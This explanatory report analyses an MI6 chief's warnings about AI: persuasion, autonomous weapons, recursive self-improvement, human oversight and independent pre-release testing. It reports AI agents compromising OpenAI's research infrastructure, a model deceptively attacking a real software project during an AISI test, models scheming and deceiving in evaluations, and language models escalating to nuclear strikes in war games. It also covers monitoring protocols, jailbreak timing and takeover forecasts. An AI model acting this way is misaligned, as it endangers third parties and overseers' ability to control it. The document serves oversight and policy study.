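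The largest experiment supports the sceptics' doubts about personalisation but not their doubts about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 models in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Personalisation moved opinions by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, had much larger effects. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

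These results support part of her warning about personalised manipulation. A chatbot that argues with someone for ten minutes is a more serious threat than an advertisement targeted by age. But the researchers paid their participants, whereas a Russian operator has to persuade strangers to start a conversation and continue it. No public study has shown a state doing this successfully on a large scale.

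### Weapons that choose their own targets

Metreweli said that AI might make autonomous weapons easier to obtain, along with chemical and biological ones. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This covers a drone that searches an area, classifies a vehicle as a tank and dives on it, but not one that a pilot steers by video or one that flies to coordinates its crew entered before launch.

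In Ukraine, much of the autonomy in drones covers the last part of a flight. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. In a study of Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar (2025) reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the midpoints of those ranges are typical, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of six or seven. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to hand over more of the flight to software.

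The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used small drone swarms more than 100 times. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Ukraine's military intelligence said the same year that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it does not show how often Russian units let the drone select targets.

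In the 2026 war with Iran, AI mattered most in planning strikes. American forces also used a cheap one-way attack drone called LUCAS in combat for the first time, but a drone of this kind can fly to a fixed position without choosing a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that people still made the final decisions on what to shoot. The Americans reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Each decision could take longer than that because many officers work at once and planners choose many targets before a war. But human review protects against mistakes only if people have time to question what the software recommends.

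This is the firmest support for Metreweli's word "accelerate". AI already speeds up fighting in existing wars. There is much less evidence that it also makes wars more likely to start or spread.

### How speed can turn a misreading into a clash

An invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose that in 2027 Russian television has spent months telling viewers that NATO will blockade Kaliningrad.

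1. Jamming disrupts the navigation of an unarmed NATO surveillance drone over the Baltic. It drifts towards a Russian naval base at 180 km/h from 60 km away, so it will arrive in 20 minutes.
2. The base's software labels it an attack drone. The software recognises 99 of every 100 real attackers, but also raises a false alarm for 1 in every 100 harmless aircraft.
3. An officer could use the 20 minutes to look through a camera or call a superior. But a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would cover the same distance in four minutes, so the commander has set the system to fire automatically at anything it labels an attacker. It shoots the drone down.
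4. A NATO warship nearby detects the launch. Its software cannot immediately tell whether the missile is heading for the drone or the ship. The captain has less than a minute and fires at the Russian radar.
5. Both governments hear about the clash after it has happened. Each can truthfully say that the other side fired on its forces.

The alarm in the second step was probably false, even if the software is 99% accurate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unidentified aircraft near the base is an attacker. Out of 100,000 aircraft, the software correctly flags 99 of the 100 attackers and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. But an officer who believes that 1 in 10 aircraft is an attacker would calculate a 92% chance that the same alarm is real.

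Deception can therefore make speed more dangerous. A fake story about a blockade, or the fake air-raid alerts that Metreweli described from her recent visit to Kyiv, can make an attack seem more likely than it is. Edward Lucas, a British expert on Russia, told Cole that Moscow seemed to be preparing the ground for an escalation based on a supposed blockade of Kaliningrad. If so, Russia's leaders would be using the story as a pretext rather than misreading the situation, and the speed of the machines would make little difference.

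People could stop the escalation at several points. The commander could require human approval to fire on slow aircraft and keep automatic fire for fast missiles. A direct communication link could help the two governments stop after the first exchange of fire. Automatic fire is dangerous here because someone applied a rule meant for a four-minute threat to a 20-minute one.

Real systems have made such mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Because Britain and the United States were allies, the mistake led to an inquiry but no retaliation, whereas an enemy could have struck back.

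### War games with language models

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five models run imaginary countries over 14 turns, with options ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes, most often with a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

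The concern persisted with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models reasoned in detail about deception and their opponents' intentions, but none of them surrendered.

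It is hard to know how alarming those results are without human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The models' choices also changed little with the backgrounds of the people they were playing, even when the researchers described extreme pacifists.

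The games have other weaknesses. A model may treat a nuclear crisis as a story that needs a dramatic ending, and small changes to the instructions can alter its choices. No government is known to let a language model order a nuclear strike. The results apply more directly to a tired official who asks a chatbot for options, but a test of that would have to measure whether the official follows the advice.

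*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND war game with human players in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This supports Metreweli's concern about pace without relying on how a chatbot plays a game. But the game was a single exercise, and its designers chose to give both sides many autonomous weapons.

### When better information prevents war

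AI could also help people avoid the kind of mistake in the Baltic example. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner outside Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Software that reliably recognised an airliner could have saved those people. AI can also search satellite images faster than a team of analysts can for signs that an army is preparing to attack or is only holding an exercise.

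How much this helps depends partly on what the information reveals. A government that can see its rival's troops returning to barracks has less reason to mobilise its own. But if AI also helps that government find the rival's hidden missile launchers, it may think it can destroy them in a first strike, and the rival may fire its missiles before they are lost. Better information also doesn't stop a government that wants a confrontation. Russian officials had the British and French denials within a day of promoting the fake call, and they kept using it.

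## AI that helps build better AI, and the demand for human control

AI agents already do much of the routine research at the companies that build them, and the best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Metreweli called recursive self-improvement "imminent" and said that AI's capabilities must not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them", according to Newsday. Burnham had given a similar warning that week. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but nobody knows whether this will continue until AI can do the research without people. If it does, having a person approve each step will be a weak safeguard.

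### How the loop works

One round of improvement goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose something to improve, such as a training method that would produce a better model from the same number of chips.
2. AI agents write the code, run small experiments and report the results.
3. Researchers pick the ideas that worked, and the company trains a new model with them.
4. The new model can do more of the research, or do it faster, so the next round may take less time.

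While people do the first and third steps, the loop can go only as fast as they can choose and check. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would do those steps too. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

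Computing power limits the loop because a company has only so many chips to test ideas on, however many ideas its agents produce. Time limits it too, since training a large model can take weeks or months. Somebody also has to judge which results are real and which ideas are worth testing.

These limits matter more as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on coding and analysis, 30 on waiting for experiments and 20 on deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take 50 days.

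### When gains compound and when they fade

Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. For example, Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The loop therefore speeds up only if each generation of AI increases the pace of research by more than the work grows. In this invented example, the first generation always takes 12 months. The columns differ in how much each generation speeds up research and how much more work the next one needs.

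| Generation | 50% faster, 20% more work | 20% faster, 20% more work | 20% faster, 50% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 12 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 12 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Total | 40.3 | 60 | 98.5 |

AI helps with the research in all three cases, but the gains compound only in the first. If they compounded that way without limit, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. This is impossible, so a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take, must eventually stop the acceleration. Debates about a "takeoff" are mostly about how capable AI would become before that happened.

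### How much of the research AI does now

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave the clearest figures on individual tasks. The company estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

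The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The doubling understates the agents' progress if the researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstates it if the researchers learned to avoid tasks the agents couldn't do.

People still matter a good deal on longer tasks. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The agents were good at fixing problems with the company's research systems, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

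Some impressive figures measure activity rather than results. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report this had reached $2,400. Experiments per researcher were also at a record high, but the company had more chips to run them on. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

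METR avoided this problem by measuring how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

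The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This is the most important number for recursive self-improvement, and outsiders cannot check it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement more credible than the company's own would be.

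Before METR published, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the acceleration might have other explanations, such as Anthropic catching up with competitors or making an unusually large, one-off increase in training. METR has since said it is confident that growth in computing power for training does not explain the faster pace, though it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

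### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through more computing power and better software. Suppose each used to add 10 points of progress a year. For the total to double from 20 points to 40 while computing power still adds 10, software has to add 30, three times as much as before.

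Better software requires researchers' work and chips to test ideas on. In Cotra's simple model both matter equally, so with the same chips, progress rises with the square root of the work, and tripling progress takes nine times the work. She puts the necessary increase at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research uses up easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to her figure, but such reports are weak support for it. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find these questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging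 their own speed.

### Who expects a takeoff

Some of the most alarmed forecasters helped develop the methods that companies use to train AI safely. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Lin reports that Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, pursue what people want.

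The disaster both men were forecasting would happen only if research moved fast and people failed to control what it produced. Someone could expect very rapid progress and still think that AI will help solve the safety problems, as OpenAI hopes it will.

METR's results persuaded several forecasters to expect faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who had earlier doubted that a feedback loop had begun. Todd now calculates that if Anthropic's internal trend continues, its models will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. These extrapolations assume that no bottleneck appears.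 METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a much slower path. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

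The two camps disagree less than their dates suggest. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the figures above existed, and its milestone covers law, teaching and every other desk job. AI could take over AI research long before it reaches that milestone, because software is easy to test and companies have focused on it. But if it did, and each improvement sped up the next, the other occupations should follow fairly quickly. A forecast of 2050 therefore implies that most of the panel did not expect a fast takeoff soon.

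People who doubt that the loop will close tend to cite computing power and judgement as obstacles. The evidence on computing power is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra research work can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their model suggested that it can, but a version in which experiments must grow along with the largest models suggested the opposite.

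Evidence from other sciences gives some support to doubts about AI's judgement. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the AI's work, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They used a chatbot rather than the agents that AI companies use, so the findings are at best a rough guide to research at those companies. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, but its agents are doing more kinds of research work than they did in January.

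### Whether "imminent" is a finding

Metreweli did not define recursive self-improvement. If she meant only that AI helps with AI research, that had already begun, and "imminent" was too cautious. If she meant AI improving itself without people, she was making a forecast, and informed people disagree by decades about when that will happen.

Anthropic had used nearly the same word a month earlier, when it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, Cotra reports. Under the company's safety policy, that means progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that, as of mid-July, the company's models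 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

MI6 talks to the AI laboratories, so Metreweli may have been repeating their view, in which case her forecast does not independently confirm theirs. The companies also have mixed motives, since fast progress appeals to investors but a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose every serious risk.

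If the forecast is right and full self-improvement is close, OpenAI's own measures should soon show agents completing multi-day tasks without intervention and doing a large share of the planning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so outsiders may recognise the change late.

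The current acceleration justifies concern about oversight, even without a takeoff. If progress has doubled in speed, a year-long safety study is out of date by what used to be two years of progress when it ends.

### A human at the decision point

Metreweli's third request to developers was to keep a human at the point of decision as AI systems gain autonomy. She also saw human control as something Britain and China could agree on. She did not specify in either case which decisions she meant, though the choice makes a large difference.

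At an AI company, a person could approve every command an agent runs, every experiment it starts, or only the training and release of each new model. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions are rare enough that managers can spend days on each one. An agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, so having a person approve each one would remove much of the reason for using it.

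According to OpenAI's figures from August, agents did 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but check that work would have only about two and a half hours for every eight hours an agent worked. In an emergency there may be far less time, as the Patriot crew found in 2003. Metreweli spoke in Doha of people feeling overwhelmed by "autonomous systems that never sleep", according to the official transcript. A rule that sends such people more requests to approve could make this worse.

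People also stop paying attention when nearly every request is harmless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. In a five-day week, the reviewer will see about a thousand requests, of which one, on average, is dangerous. Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those warnings were unimportant, which teaches people to ignore the rest.

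Even an attentive reviewer may not understand what they are approving, particularly if the agent knows more about the subject. When something goes wrong, the company can still blame the reviewer, who barely controlled the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### What could work better

A developer can require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, paying money or releasing a model. Agents can do the rest in a closed environment, with no access to anything they could seriously damage. The reviewer then gets a few important requests instead of hundreds of trivial ones. Someone still has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and a series of steps that each look harmless can be dangerous in combination.

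Another approach uses AI to help with the checking. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) tested a system where a weaker but more trusted model screened a stronger model's code and passed the most suspicious pieces to people. This makes good use of scarce human time, but it depends on the weaker model flagging the right code. OpenAI and AISI both warn that frontier models are getting harder to oversee as they become more capable.

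The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that adding a reviewer is enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. The same test would suit AI developers, who could mix some harmless but forbidden requests in with the real ones and publish how many their reviewers caught.

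Human control can also mean the power to stop. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, early signs that its Astra model had dangerous cyber abilities led to further restrictions. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI studied fell by 59.2%, but its researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

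People made the decision and OpenAI obeyed it, so in that sense the control worked. The decision changed which models the company trained much more than how much training it did. A wider slowdown would also have to cover rival companies, since a developer that stops alone falls behind those that continue. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

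## The request that developers allow testing before release

Metreweli's main request was that AI developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. Britain's AISI already tests leading American models this way, but only because the companies agree to it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them, but it reversed that decision in October. Outside testers have found serious faults that developers then fixed, but testers cannot prove that a model is safe, and in Britain they have no power to stop a release.

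### How a pre-release test works

The developer first decides how much the testers can see. Testers normally use the model over a connection to the developer's computers, so they never hold a copy of it. Each kind of access lets them answer a different question.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, as a customer would have | Whether the safeguards hold | What the model could do for someone who got past them |
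| Use with the safeguards removed | The most the model can do | How well the public version is protected |
| Internal documents and interviews with staff | How the company trained the model and what its own tests found | Whatever the company leaves out |

Testers want a version without safeguards because a refusal can hide an ability. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on a hacking test even if it could easily write one, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

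Testers often have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had been giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

A short test is especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100 runs. The chance that 300 runs are all clean is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. After 300 clean runs, testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. To be as confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean runs. Even at that lower rate, a model used ten million times a day could misbehave about a thousand times a day.

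Testers measure what a model can do, how hard its safeguards are to defeat and whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. One way to measure safeguards is to time how long an expert takes to get past them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting forbidden biological information from the older model, and more than seven hours for the newer one. The experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

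The developer usually sees the results first and summarises some of them in the safety report it publishes with the model. AISI publishes some findings but keeps others confidential, because a full description of a working attack would help attackers.

After testing, the company decides whether to release the model. In spring 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it, but could have ignored the advice.

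### What testing has found

Testing is most clearly useful when it finds a fault that the developer can fix quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

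During a cyber exercise in AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, the model used deception to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

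The episode supports Metreweli's request, but with two complications. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, so AISI found this behaviour after some customers had the model. AISI had also run the exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so its own setup exposed an outsider to the attack. Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards need to contain it at least as well as its developer does.

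A developer's own tests can also lead it to cancel a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release Astra 6.1 because internal testing showed that the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Cancels Release of Newest Model Due to Safety Concerns* (2026). The company's annual developer conference was scheduled for the next day.

That is good evidence that OpenAI takes at least some of its tests seriously. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber abilities. An independent evaluator with access to both models could have told the public whether the later one passed the tests the earlier one failed, or whether OpenAI changed the tests.

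### The White House and AISI

The Trump administration had been taking more control of new models since the summer. Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which organisations got early access to their most powerful cyber models. Officials then began making that choice, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. That may be legally correct, but it leaves out how hard such requests are to refuse.

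In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

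The number of models AISI lost access to is less clear. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, acknowledged that it did not have Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had held back within a month and included OpenAI's two new models in the ban, but neither company confirmed this. AISI could test Opus 5.5 after its launch, as any customer could, though too late to influence the release, but it had no such access to Mythos 5.1.

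American officials gave two reasons. One official told Politico that the US reviews every new frontier model first "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the government also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. More broadly, President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

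The security reason is serious. A model that can find unknown software flaws is a hacking tool, and a more effective one without safeguards. Whoever has it first can search other countries' systems as well as their own. This justifies giving American defenders a head start of a few weeks, but it is a weaker reason to shut out a close ally that already receives classified American warnings about such flaws. The British have also been testing models for three years and can share what they find in return.

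Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, and Kommersant, citing Politico, wrote that the companies did not object. They had little to gain from opposing it, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon and both companies need the US government's goodwill for contracts and export permissions. A voluntary arrangement with a foreign government is easy to give up under that pressure.

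The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report and described a general softening of the American stance on safety, because Trump's AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents involving their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says it also covered Google DeepMind.

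By the time Metreweli spoke in December, AISI was again publishing work on at least one important model it had received early. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* includes tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. But Britain had received no public guarantee that the White House would not make the same request again. Metreweli could ask developers for access in Doha, but American developers may not be able to make that decision alone.

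### AISI's powers and budget

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the government's science department, so it is part of the civil service and has none of the powers of a regulator. It cannot require a company to hand over a model, fine one that refuses or delay a launch.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan compared AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, with the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison unintentionally revealed that AISI has less power to enter, since the law allowed the four inspectors to walk into any working mill, whereas AISI's experts have to wait for an invitation. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but the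 changes to the law he was preparing at the time would require operators of critical national infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, and did not deal with access to models.

Metreweli complained about AISI's funding. If the world spends $2 trillion on AI, the 0.004% share that Constantin reported comes to $80 million, or about £60 million. AiSeek's *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, gives her figures as £80 million a year out of more than £2 trillion. AISI's budget in 2025 was about £66 million. The research company Gartner forecast in January 2026 that the world would spend $2.5 trillion on AI that year.

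In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI but did not specify over how many years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, and the table uses the same exchange rate. The last two rows assume that AISI would otherwise receive £80 million a year.

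| AISI's annual budget | World spending on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million | $2 trillion | 0.004% |
| £80 million | £2 trillion | 0.004% |
| £66 million | $2.5 trillion | 0.0035% |
| £120 million, if the new money lasts three years | £2 trillion | 0.006% |
| £200 million, if AISI gets all of it in one year | £2 trillion | 0.01% |

Her figure is about right on any reasonable assumption, but it is less helpful for judging whether AISI has enough. Running a model is often cheap. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. Skilled staff are scarcer. They have to build new tests as models solve the old ones, and on 22 September they would have had three new models to examine at once. Extra money helps most if AISI can use it to hire people who would earn several times as much at the AI companies.

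Government money does not guarantee independence either. The Treasury's announcement also said that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This arrangement is separate from AISI and may be a sensible way to get expensive research done. But ministers who depend on the companies' support for the laboratory may find it harder to publish AISI results that embarrass those companies.

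### How other testers get access

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 to test their models before and after release. AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. Butcher writes that Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and that several of them signed a self-regulation accord in Washington in the autumn. In the September dispute, the White House insisted on seeing the models before anyone else did, although it opposed binding safety tests in principle.

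The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, including by trying to make the models behave badly. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order the model off the European market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission might not act until people are already using the model.

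Private evaluators depend on contracts with developers for access to models. According to Lin, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own risk assessors in October 2026. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company can require it to leave out certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

Evaluators who work inside a company throughout the year have a better chance of noticing problems that pre-release testing can miss. A company may use a new model in its own research for weeks or months before selling it. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised its research systems while working inside the company. If Metreweli is right that self-improving AI is imminent, the first dangerous model could do its damage before the test she proposes.

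Contracts can also give evaluators too little access. Apollo Research complained in December 2026 about the scope of its audit of OpenAI. An evaluator can answer only the questions that its access allows, but people who hear about an audit may assume that it covered everything important.

### Whether Chinese developers accept outside testing

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering AI chatbots to the public in China. Officials check how the models answer politically sensitive questions, among other things, and can refuse registration, a power over releases that AISI does not have. However, the regulator is part of the Chinese state, and its checks have focused more on what a chatbot says to users than on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

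Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given AISI or another foreign evaluator a frontier model before release.

AISI can test Chinese open-weight models without permission once anyone can download them, and it has done so with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders can use the results to learn what attackers may soon be able to do. But the results come too late for Metreweli's purpose, because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Joint testing with China would therefore have to happen before release.

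| Tester | Must the developer cooperate? | Can the tester stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No |
| CAISI | No, though the White House can apply pressure | Not formally |
| European Commission | Yes, for powerful models on the EU market | It can restrict or withdraw a model |
| METR at Anthropic | As far as their agreement requires | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | As far as their agreement requires | No |
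| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for services to the Chinese public | Yes |

### Secrecy and delay

Developers worry that outside testers will leak their secrets, while governments worry that a hostile state will steal a powerful model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, told The Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models", Butcher reports. If Irving is right, evaluators who use a model on the developer's own computers add little to that risk, though evaluators who read internal documents add more because they remember what they read.

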